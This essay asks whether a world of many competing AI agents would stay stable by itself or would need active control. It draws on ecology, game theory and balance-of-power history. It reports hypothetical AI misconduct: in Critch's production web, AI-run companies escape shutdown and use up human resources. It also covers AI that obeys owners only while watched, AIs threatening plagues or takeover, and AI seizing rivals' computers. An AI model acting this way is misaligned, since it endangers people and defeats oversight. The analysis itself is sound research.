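# Will a World of Many AI Systems Stabilise on Its Own, or Does It Need Active Control?

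## What "stable" means and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as web browsers, program code and payment accounts. Companies, governments and individuals can each run their own. When thousands of agents from rival owners share markets, networks and computing power, nobody is in charge of them all. Some writers expect the agents' reactions to one another to keep such a population in order. Others expect it to drift, collapse or fall under one party's control unless people create and maintain the conditions for stability.

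The debate uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "singleton" and "multipolar". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. In a multipolar world, which Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014), several AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives a simpler definition, that no single agent takes over the world.

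We can't tell which of these worlds we live in by counting AI systems. Bostrom noted that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton could even arise without a ruler. If enough agents adopted a moral code that favoured its own followers, and if they could monitor and enforce it, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join, and the code might end up governing the whole world. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. So a market of ten thousand competing agents may still be part of a singleton, if something above the market can overrule every one of them.

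### Four meanings of stability

People can mean different things when they call a multipolar world stable. Some mean that no single winner emerges. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of possible outcomes, uses the word this way to distinguish multipolar scenarios that persist from those that give way to something else. Others mean that the system recovers from shocks, so that the earlier pattern of trade returns after a large agent fails or a network goes down. Stability can also mean the absence of damaging swings in prices, access to computing power or the balance between rivals. Many people think the word is worth using only if humans stay safe and keep their influence over events.

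An economy can have no single winner, recover quickly and run smoothly while people lose out. Suppose a hundred owners run agents that can do every job a person can do. Courts protect property, no owner stays ahead for long, prices barely move, and when one firm fails, its rivals serve its customers by the next morning. According to *Superintelligence 17*'s summary of Bostrom's analysis, human labour would earn about what its cheap machine substitutes cost, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Capital, including the AI systems themselves, would earn all the income. Its owners would become very wealthy, and people who own none would depend on charity or redistribution.

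The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the guide quotes, disputes the premise. He expects smart machines always to complement human work, though they will complement different people than before. Those who work well with the machines will earn much more, and the wealthy will employ others in something like personal service. The guide answers that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to imagine the person earning more than the machine costs to run. If Cowen is right, this harm is smaller, but the meanings of "stable" still differ, because a market can run smoothly whichever view of wages is correct.

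Conflict can also keep a world multipolar without keeping people safe. *The polarity problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, considers long and ineffectual warfare among superintelligent AI systems. Neither side wins, so the world stays multipolar, and humanity suffers as a bystander. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still judge, tentatively, that many such systems would be safer for people than one, since people would be less likely to lose all their power. They value a multipolar world as a means to human safety, and how well it serves that end depends on how often lasting conflict breaks out, which they leave open.

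### A ball in a landscape of valleys

Ecologists have argued for decades about what stability means in systems that nobody manages, and their vocabulary is more exact than the everyday one. *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003) describes every conceivable state of a system as a point on a landscape, and its actual state as a ball on the surface. Left alone, the ball rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. The valley is a basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions that lead to the same long-run state. A system with a single valley always returns to it, but where a system with several ends up depends on its history.

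The ball can leave its valley in two ways. A hard enough push may carry it over the ridge. Among AI agents, the sudden failure of a model that half the market relies on might be such a push. The valley may also grow shallower or narrower until a slight nudge, or none at all, sends the ball elsewhere. Either route can produce a regime shift, which is a large, lasting and often rapid change in how a system is organised. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) reports that theory attributes surprisingly large shifts of this kind to alternative stable states, meaning two or more valleys under the same outside conditions. Ecologists still disagree about whether the evidence shows that real lakes and reefs have them.

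A slow variable is a gradually changing condition that sets how much disturbance a system can take. The standard example is nutrients washing into a shallow lake. As they accumulate, the lake's clear state becomes less resilient, until slightly different spring weather is enough to turn the water murky with algae. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, describe the general pattern that as resilience declines, smaller and smaller shocks can push a system past recovery. Nobody has established what the slow variables in a population of AI agents would be. Plausible candidates are the share of agents that run on the same underlying model and the number of people who could still do the agents' work if the agents stopped.

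After a collapse, restoring the conditions that held just before it may not bring the old state back. The ball now rests in a different valley, which may persist until someone moves conditions much further back. This effect, called hysteresis, matters to anyone in charge because, as Beisner and colleagues put it, some configurations are easy to enter and much harder to leave. They add that a system can have several stable states without hysteresis, so an easy recovery does not prove that only one valley exists.

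Feedback, in which an effect acts back on its own cause, shapes the landscape. Negative feedback counteracts a change. For example, a high price draws in more sellers, which lowers the price. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when an AI company with more customers earns more, builds a better system and wins more customers. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reviews why a system can have several stable states, or valleys, only if it contains a positive feedback loop. Such a loop does not guarantee more than one valley.

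By their definition, the sign of a loop is the product of the signs of the influences in it, so two harmful influences make a positive loop. If two rivals each weaken the other and one gains a little, the other shrinks and does less damage in return, so the first gains more. Rivalry can therefore turn a small lead into a large one, though it can also restrain the strong. In the standard model of two competing species, as Beisner and colleagues recount, one drives out the other when competition between the species is stronger than competition within each of them, and which one survives depends on the starting numbers. Anyone arguing that competing AI systems will check one another therefore has to specify how strongly they compete and over what.

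Paige and colleagues point out that most systems do not exactly follow a fixed landscape, and that in systems with many dimensions the boundary between basins may be so intricate that numerical predictions near it deserve caution. They also stress that stability is always relative to a class of disturbances. A community that lacks some species can look stable until someone introduces that species. Likewise, if a population of AI agents has survived price crashes and network failures, that does not show it would remain stable if a far more capable agent arrived.

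### How fast a system returns, and how hard a push it survives

Recovery after a shock can also mean two things, which the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still persist. Holling argued that constancy matters for a device engineered to do specific tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions, because its user wants every small departure corrected at once. In a system that continually meets the unexpected, constancy matters less than whether the relationships within the system persist.

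In the landscape, the ball returns faster after a push if the valley's sides are steep, and it can take a larger push without leaving if the valley is wide. When the slope is gentle and pushes come in series, the ball is still on its way back when the next one arrives, so several small pushes may move it out of the valley even if one alone could not.

Holling's best-known case is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare in between. When budworms are rare, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. After the fir matures, a run of unusually dry years lets the budworm escape its natural enemies, multiply and kill fir over wide areas, until the loss of trees reduces its own numbers. Spruce and birch, which suffer less, then increase, and young fir grows up among them. These wild swings in budworm numbers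 allow both the insect and the mixture of trees to persist. Holling concluded that this community is highly unstable and that its instability makes it enormously resilient.

Two of the meanings of stability therefore conflict. A system may swing violently and still last for centuries, while a steady one may have little capacity to absorb a surprise. A long calm in an AI-run market thus doesn't prove that the market is healthy. This doesn't make crashes welcome, since a cycle that preserves a forest still kills most of the mature fir, and an economic equivalent would harm people even if the market survived.

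Holling (1973) also suggested ways to measure resilience. One is the area of the region from which the system returns. Another is how far the lowest point on the valley's rim is above its floor, which indicates how much the underlying forces would have to change before every path led to extinction. Holling conceded that such measurements require immense knowledge of the system. Ecologists rarely have that knowledge even for a forest they have studied for decades, and it would be harder to get for AI agents whose owners replace them every few months.

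Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, later gave the two ideas the names now in use. "Engineering resilience" is resistance to disturbance and speed of return, and "ecological resilience" is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes its structure. Brown and Williams (2015), in *Resilience and Resource Management*, found no common agreement on a definition of resilience after more than 40 years of research. Disaster planners often mean a quick return to normal, while ecologists mean how much disturbance a system can absorb. An official who promises a resilient market for AI agents could mean either, and the two may require opposite policies.

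### Control comes in degrees

Active control means deliberate action to keep a system in a chosen state. It ranges from rules that somebody writes once to an authority that can overrule everyone, so there are options between leaving a multipolar world alone and controlling it completely.

| Step | What happens | Illustration among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No shared rules | Order comes only from the participants' own reactions | Agents stop trading with an agent that cheated them |
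| Fixed background rules | Everyone faces the same rules, which do not change with events | Owners must pay their agents' debts |
| Monitoring with correction | Somebody measures the whole and adjusts limits when it drifts | A supervisor slows trading when agents begin to act alike |
| Central authority | One body can overrule every participant | A world government decides which agents may run |

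Hardly anyone defends the top row as it stands. Even the lightly regulated economy that *Superintelligence 17* describes has strong property rights, which someone has to enforce. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AI systems to one but do not rely on that outcome arising on its own. They build their models to find interventions that would make a multipolar outcome more likely, and they mention systems for detecting and disabling dangerous AI as a separate possibility.

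Inoue comes closer to trusting self-balancing in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper. It describes an "ecosystem scenario" in which AI systems, people and companies depend on one another, and expects this arrangement to be about as robust as natural ecosystems. But Inoue says this outcome depends on working mechanisms for collective decisions, without which agents grab short-term gains, exhaust shared resources or pass their errors along the network. The comparison with nature is also less reassuring than it first appears, because Holling's ecosystems absorb disturbance only up to a boundary.

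People who see advantages in central authority do not ask for uniform command either. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and valued its power to stop arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a less coordinated world, rivals may overtake or invade a country that ruins itself, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within itself. A superintelligent one might go almost unnoticed in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. An authority at the bottom of the table can therefore behave, most of the time, like the fixed rules two rows above it, but it differs from them in the power it holds in reserve.

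Most of the disagreement falls in the middle of the scale. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we should not expect many of the challenges of very rapid AI progress to go well by default, and it lists agreements to share power among the possible solutions. Such an agreement could be a fixed rule, or it could need constant inspection and revision. Holling's work supports revision. Holling warned in 1996 that fixed rules aimed at a constant yield of fish, timber or cattle produce systems that gradually lose resilience and then break down under disturbances they could once absorb.

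Rules that respond to events are hard to classify as either outside conditions or part of the system. Beisner and colleagues note that fishing pressure counts as an outside condition when fleets ignore the state of the stock, and as part of the system when catches respond to it quickly. Likewise, a regulator's limit on AI agents becomes part of the system if the agents' owners can get it changed as soon as it hurts them.

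Holling's alternative to fixed rules was adaptive management, which treats each policy partly as an experiment and revises it as results come in. This requires continual monitoring, which Holling and Sundstrom observe is always possible to start but difficult to sustain.

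## The case that many AI systems will keep one another in check

If people can't sustain the monitoring that adaptive management requires, AI systems might do it for them by watching one another. Serious defenders of this idea draw on political history, biology, game theory and the behaviour of states. Several of them also want rules that somebody would have to write and enforce.

### Rivals that police one another

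In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argues that nothing has ever curbed the powerful, from thieves to kings, except competition with rivals of similar strength in arenas built to limit cheating, such as markets, courts and elections. He also argues that AI systems will soon act too fast for people to follow, so only other AI systems will be able to catch them lying. He concludes that people should make AI systems compete and reward them for reporting each other's misdeeds. Enforcement would then improve as the systems do, because the watchers would have the same abilities as the systems they watch.

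Nobody can punish a program that copies itself, changes its name and disappears. Brin's WIRED essay therefore proposes that each powerful AI have a registered identity anchored in a specific piece of hardware, which he calls a "soul kernel". The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to verify its identity and refuse to do business with it if the check failed. A weaker system would need a stronger, registered one to vouch for it. Systems that exposed wrongdoing would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. A system that lost its kernel, perhaps through a court ruling, would have to find another trusted host or operate as an outlaw.

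This still requires a lot of oversight, since somebody has to give out the rewards and judge the accusations. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) agreed with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin also proposed that systems which grow and behave well should reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, to keep the competition fair. This is in effect a limit on size, and someone would have to enforce it against the largest systems.

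Brin (2026) is a leading advocate of rivalry among AI systems, but expects it to collapse unless someone maintains it. *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* argues that every competitive system quickly dissolves and fails without an entity that makes regulations, and that pyramids of power are likely to be "attractor states" anywhere in the universe. In the landscape of valleys described earlier, top-down rule would be a deep valley and fair competition a shallow one. Brin prefers fair competition because it produces far more wealth and invention, and hopes that AI systems will prefer it for the same reason.

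Rewarding informers also invites false accusations, and two systems that expect to keep meeting may both gain more from ignoring each other's offences than from reporting them. Under Brin's proposal, customers can punish an unregistered system only if most of them check for registration, and a cheap unregistered system would tempt them not to.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, had reached a similar conclusion from economics. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. They start from the premise that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people and machines and far more capable than any of its members. It has no single goal, but people enter voluntary exchanges only when they expect to gain, so those exchanges tend to make somebody better off and nobody worse off, which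 economists call a Pareto improvement. Corporations and states are also superintelligences of a sort, and civilisation has survived their rivalry. Peterson and colleagues infer that putting AGI in many hands at once, serving many different ends under checks and balances, is safer than trying to give one all-powerful system the right goals.

Peterson and colleagues argue that anyone able to choose the goals of the first AGI should also be able to stop it from taking over the world. If so, designers don't need to settle what humanity really wants, a question on which philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues point to the framers of the United States Constitution, who aimed mainly to prevent tyranny, not to design the best possible government.

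The comparison with corporations is limited because corporations consist of people, who think at human speed and have to live in the world their employer affects. The idea that AGI will join civilisation gradually also fits a slow transition, but Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden one is more likely.

Their plan also depends on secure computers, because an AI agent keeps to agreed rules only as long as it cannot break into the machines that enforce them. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but hardly anyone uses them because replacing the underlying software would cost too much. According to Peterson and colleagues, a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative is unlikely to spread. A trustworthy processor would be at least ten times slower. The market therefore fails to supply the security that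 a market of AI agents would need to balance itself.

For weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, the same paper proposes a network of monitors that watch each other and act at once against any that malfunction. Once running, the network would hold "an effective monopoly of force", which would make it close to a singleton. The transition to such a network is also dangerous, because whoever is ready first may prefer to attack before the others catch up, and fear of this gives each side a reason to strike. Peterson and colleagues write that they see no simple answer.

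Even if the balance held, people might not benefit. When a company replaces a worker with an AI agent, the company and the agent's owner both gain from a voluntary deal, but the worker, who had no part in it, loses. Peterson and colleagues accept that civilisation serves people only while they have skills or capital to offer. Like Bostrom, they expect machines to undercut human labour, so they support Inheritance Day, a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to give everyone alive on that day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of each share and release it gradually, because nobody has experience of managing such property. The distribution would have to happen before people lost their bargaining power, and it would require a political decision because markets would not produce it.

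The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, makes a more modest case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. It compares the dangers of a multipolar world with those of a single authority. Such an authority might lock in its own values permanently, attract ruthless people who want to control it, and give attackers a single, very tempting target. It would also test its AI systems less thoroughly than a population of rivals would. The essay concedes that a multipolar world has serious dangers too, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons and repeated attempts at takeover. It concludes that many systems may be the lesser evil, a possibility it says researchers have neglected. This conclusion could hold even if a multipolar world is unstable.

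*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests how order might arise without a central broker. Rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, because finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing promises is too expensive. AI assistants could do much of this work cheaply. Agents able to read one another's code could even check in advance whether a partner would keep its word, which people cannot do. But cartels also depend on such agreements, so if binding promises become easy to make, a group of AI owners can use them to coordinate against everyone else.

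A reader of the essay noted that having several AI systems at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want, and also more likely that at least one is badly aligned. Suppose there are five systems, each with an independent 80% chance of being well aligned. The probability that at least one is well aligned is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the probability that at least one is badly aligned is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five run on the same underlying model, they are either all well aligned or all badly aligned, so the probabilities become 80% and 20%, the same as for one system.

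A correlated failure occurs when many systems make the same mistake at once because they share a design, training or information. The calculation shows why systems need different origins to police one another, and why even that may not be enough. A group of independent systems almost certainly includes a good one to side with, but it probably also includes a bad one to fight. The outcome then depends on how much damage the bad one can do before the others stop it.

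### The argument from nature

Some writers expect AI systems to show restraint without outside enforcement, because they see such restraint throughout nature. They say that mutualism, conflict avoidance and indifference between powerful creatures with different goals are far more common than destruction. In mutualism, the creatures help each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young, and the wolves, which seem to catch rodents more easily there, leave the young alone. In conflict avoidance, they keep apart, as swimmers and jellyfish do, because a detour is easier than a fight. Indifference is the most common of the three, and describes how people and plankton take no notice of each other. Companies and even criminal gangs also tend to look for new markets, or divide up the old ones, before they try to destroy their rivals.

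To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument must also assume that greater capability does not change how often agents destroy, avoid, ignore or cooperate with one another. Greater capability makes it easier to destroy others, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. If we could talk to ants, for example, we might hire them to inspect narrow pipes. On this view, capability alone gives no reason to expect more destruction than we see in nature, and AI systems will most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. The same reasoning would apply between AI systems whose goals conflict.

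But the relationships we can observe are the ones that lasted. Suppose 100 pairs of species meet for the first time. In 60 pairs, one species wipes out the other, and in the remaining 40 the two coexist. A biologist who arrives a century later would find only the 40 surviving pairs and conclude that species nearly always get along, though most of the meetings ended in extinction.

When people have watched new relationships from the beginning, things have often gone badly. Hundreds of species of cichlid fish disappeared from Lake Victoria after the Nile perch arrived, and the brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds. Most new companies fail too. These examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the disasters, and many introduced species die out or do little harm. The objection therefore shows that we can't predict how a new relationship will develop by counting today's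 peaceful ones, but it doesn't show that a population of AI systems would destroy itself.

The count is also misleading because most pairs of species, such as people and plankton, never compete for anything. Those pairs provide no evidence about what happens when a much stronger party wants what a weaker one has. Even if greater capability makes every option easier, it can change which one a system chooses. People cooperate partly because one person can do so little alone, and an AI system that can run more copies of itself has less need of partners. Indifference becomes more dangerous as the stronger party uses more of the world. People have harmed many rainforest species without wishing to. Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario describes this danger in an economy where automated companies trade with one another and gradually use up what people need.

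Defenders of the argument also set a low standard for success. They count domestication as a peaceful outcome, and they call the relationship between people and mosquitoes stable because mosquitoes survive as a group, however many we kill. By that standard, the argument would still hold even if AI systems managed people like livestock.

### Copying the opponent's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied an idea from game theory to a contest between people and AI systems that don't share their goals. In some games, the second player provably has no winning strategy, because the first player could use any such strategy instead. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever these AI systems could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The people would seek flexible influence,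 which is useful for many purposes, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. The people, with AI systems that serve them, divide into 99 groups with 1% each, so there are 100 players of equal size. If every group pursues influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, all 100 players have the same expected share by symmetry. Each share is 1%, so people as a whole can expect to keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. A majority could probably do better in practice, since it can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

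Each group only has to search for good strategies as well as its opponent does, not copy the opponent's. This matters because copying is often too slow. If striking first decides everything, 99 groups that want to live in peace can't counter one that doesn't, unless they discover how in time.

The result is also an average. Suppose one of the 100 players will end up with everything, and each is equally likely to be that player. People's expected share is still 99%, but they have a 1% chance of losing everything, and the world becomes a singleton either way. Even if the assumption holds perfectly, it protects the expected share of human values but does not ensure that power stays divided.

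Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important, in Christiano's view, is a failure of alignment. If people can build very capable AI but can't direct it, then building one is a good plan only for someone who happens to share its goals. Several of the others matter especially for a world of many systems:

- People are fragile. An AI that doesn't need a living biosphere can threaten to release a plague, while its human opponents can't make a matching threat. If an AI's goals depend on what a particular person wants, an opponent can also manipulate that person.
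- A small group may threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority has more to lose and can't copy the threat.
- AI systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to merge into one efficient coalition. People might not manage to form 99 others that work equally well.
- People want things besides long-run influence. If they invest only a tenth of their resources in it and the AI invests everything, the effective stakes are 9.9 to 1, and the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%.

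Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't literally true but is close enough to guide planning. Some readers of the list thought it supported the opposite conclusion. One of their objections, which bears on whether people keep control, was that an AI that defers to its owners must wait for them to see the value of what it proposes. The owners would be like a chess player who can tell that the opponent is gaining ground but can't find a reply, and who could compete only by letting a machine choose every move. Christiano answered that owners can ask for flexible influence in general terms, and that an AI that understood this request would collect whatever resources its rivals found useful. The exchange left open whether people can give instructions that broad and still correct the AI when it misunderstands them.

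In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would happen if alignment were solved and everybody's AI faithfully served its owner's values. Some values might still win because of their content. Carlsmith's example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while someone who wanted to build something with that galaxy would not, so if speed decides the race, everyone else falls behind.

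A small advantage, if it compounds, can be enough for one AI system to catch up with all the others combined. Suppose the system starts with 1% of all resources and increases its holdings by 11% a year, while everyone else's grow by 10%. It would catch up after about 500 years.

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an arms race, though people often confuse the two. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so better ways of making binding promises could help all of them. Negotiation can't help against a locust, because the locust likes the race. The remaining options are to prevent anyone from creating such values, or to keep whoever holds them from becoming strong, perhaps by limiting growth, reproduction or military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because a body able to enforce those limits might become tyrannical or stagnate, but judges that the best futures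 would require a good deal of such control.

The case has weak points, some of which Carlsmith mentions. One strategy can beat another in some environments and lose to it in others, so there may be no single ranking of competitiveness. Locusts are also an extreme example, chosen so that no bargain with them is possible. A commenter on the talk estimated a roughly 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, which would let civilisations with other values hold what they had already settled. On that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would still lose about a fifth of the future's expected value, which is an enormous loss. The estimate also concerns a kind of warfare that nobody has seen.

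### The balance of power among states

States have always lived without a world government, so they are the best-documented test of self-balancing. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory of how states balance one another its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Its premises, as the think tank Defense Priorities (2024) sets them out, are that no authority stands above states and that states want to survive without being dominated, so they seek at least enough power to be secure. Waltz inferred that when one state grows threatening, the others will arm, form alliances or copy whatever made it strong. A balance forms even though nobody intends it, much as a market price emerges from traders who each want only a good deal.

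This reasoning doesn't require goodwill or a central authority. If it holds for states, it might also hold for AI systems or their owners, who would likewise have no authority above them and would want to survive. Modern European history seems to support it, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. But scholars first found the pattern in Europe, so that history can't serve as an independent test.

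Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, assembled eight case studies of other international systems, covering more than 2,000 years. They found that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Some systems stayed balanced for long periods, and in others one power came to dominate.

In ancient China, the state of Qin had conquered all of its major rivals by 221 BCE. The rivals had allied against Qin more than once, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals and then defeated the members individually. In India, the kingdom of Magadha absorbed its neighbours until its Mauryan rulers controlled most of the subcontinent. Around 200 BCE, Greek states that feared Macedon appealed to Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon and eventually ruled the Greek states too, so their attempt to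 restore the balance helped to end it. *The balance of power in world history*, the companion volume of case studies by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, includes East Asia between 1300 and 1900, where most of China's neighbours accepted its leading position instead of uniting against it, which produced a long-lasting but hierarchical order.

Wohlforth and colleagues found several reasons why balancing fails. Each threatened state would like the others to take on the burden of resisting. Leaders are often unsure which rival is the real danger until it is too late, and domestic politics can keep them from copying a successful rival's reforms. A conqueror's ability to keep its gains depends largely on whether it can govern them. Some empires stopped growing because they could not administer more territory, and some systems regained their balance because new states joined from outside.

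Most of these findings are discouraging when applied to AI. Owners of rival systems would also hope that somebody else would confront the leader. They might be less able than ancient kings to tell who was ahead, since progress in software is harder to see. The limit on administration could matter most. An ancient empire had to find loyal governors for each new province, but an AI system that captured a rival's computers could run copies of itself on them immediately. If so, one of the limits that kept past conquerors from taking everything would hardly apply. But AI developers copy one another's methods faster than ancient states copied armies and tax systems, which should help laggards catch up.

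Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, whose author also reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, argues that the stronger variants of the theory cannot withstand the evidence. A weaker version may survive, one that accepts the pressures Waltz described as real but drops his prediction about where they lead. States do worry about relative power and often resist a rising rival, but whether they succeed depends on other things. For AI systems, that would mean expecting attempts to restrain a leader without counting on their success.

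Even a successful balance of power benefits only those who take part in it. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others. This preserved the balance between the three but eliminated the Polish state. If people became the weak party among strong AI systems, a stable balance between those systems might similarly come at people's expense.

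### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the logic of balancing to the race for superintelligence. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so its rivals have strong reasons to stop it. They also have the means, since large AI projects depend on data centres that spies can penetrate, hackers can disrupt and missiles can hit. Each state knows this, so each should be deterred from making an open bid for supremacy. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

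The three said this standoff was roughly the situation that already exists between the great powers, which makes it sound self-balancing. But they also wanted governments to maintain it by agreeing on how a confrontation would escalate, placing data centres away from cities and making AI projects easier to inspect. The balance they described is between states, and each state would still have to control the AI systems on its own territory.

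Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. A missile launch is unmistakable, but states have no agreed threshold for progress towards superintelligence, and that progress may depend on an algorithm that spies never see. A state could disperse its computing, bury it or keep copies of its models in several places, so sabotage might delay it by only a few months. Bombing a data centre inside a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, so its government might not believe the threat. If AI began to improve itself quickly, rival states might notice too late to stop it.

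MAIM also pushes uncertain states to act early. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can wait because it expects to be able to retaliate even after an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, since afterwards it may be powerless. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* counts this among the dangers of a single winner, warning that the belief that somebody is about to take over could be enough to provoke a catastrophic first strike. The fear that is supposed to keep the world multipolar could therefore start a war in which people are the main victims.

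## The case that competition will drift or break down without control

People who expect a multipolar world to go wrong mostly worry about disasters that nobody decides to cause, unlike a first strike, which somebody has to order. Each company, government or AI system does what makes sense given what its rivals are doing, and together they produce a result that none of them wanted.

### Competition as a process that outlasts its participants

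AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is in front chooses the route, but it hardly matters who that is, so the process is agent-agnostic. Anyone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

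In Critch's main example, the process is competitive pressure to produce more, and the result is the "production web":

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival technology companies use it to sell management software, and managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that keep human managers make decisions more slowly and fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
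3. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade mainly with one another because they can close deals fastest. Together they can soon operate without any input from outside.
4. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Most of the remaining workers leave with generous retirement packages.
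5. Goods become very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Courts can't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
6. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

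Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending is always the same because competition removes whatever is slow, including people. Closing one company would achieve little, since another would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself and to give AI systems strong preferences against harming people.

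Deterrence can work the same way. Critch imagines two countries that each promise all-out retaliation if their AI monitoring systems detect an attack. One system malfunctions, setting off the retaliation, and everybody dies. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they have orders to act on the system's alerts.

The finished production web would meet several of the earlier definitions of stability, even though it would kill everyone. It would have no single winner and would survive the loss of any one company.

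### Why would an aligned company turn on its owners?

Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, objected in the comments that the story leaves out the crucial step, which is why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. A company whose AI managers did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade quickly and produce efficiently, but for the shareholders' benefit. Its automated chief executive could tell the board if it saw a catastrophe coming. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the remedy is to build AI that does what its owners want. One detail of the story supports this reading, since Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters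 left over from early training.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first the automated executive consults the board regularly. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law discourages them from trying. Small departures also add up. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, and it has practically no chance of making none.

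Christiano replied that an AI which serves its owners only while they are checking is a central example of misalignment, so this part of the dispute is about what the word "misalignment" means. The more important disagreement was over how much a company or country gives up by looking after people. Christiano thought it was very little. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share would fall by only about a third.

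Critch accepted that concern for human values would be only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but feared the early stages. A faction in one country might drop that concern to do business faster. The country would pull ahead, and its rivals would copy the faction to keep up. Each step would be too small to make anyone call for negotiations. Christiano asked why the faction would be faster, since people who care about human welfare can invest just as heavily. Without a speed advantage, the faction would put no pressure on rivals to copy it, and Critch's answers did not persuade Christiano that it would have one.

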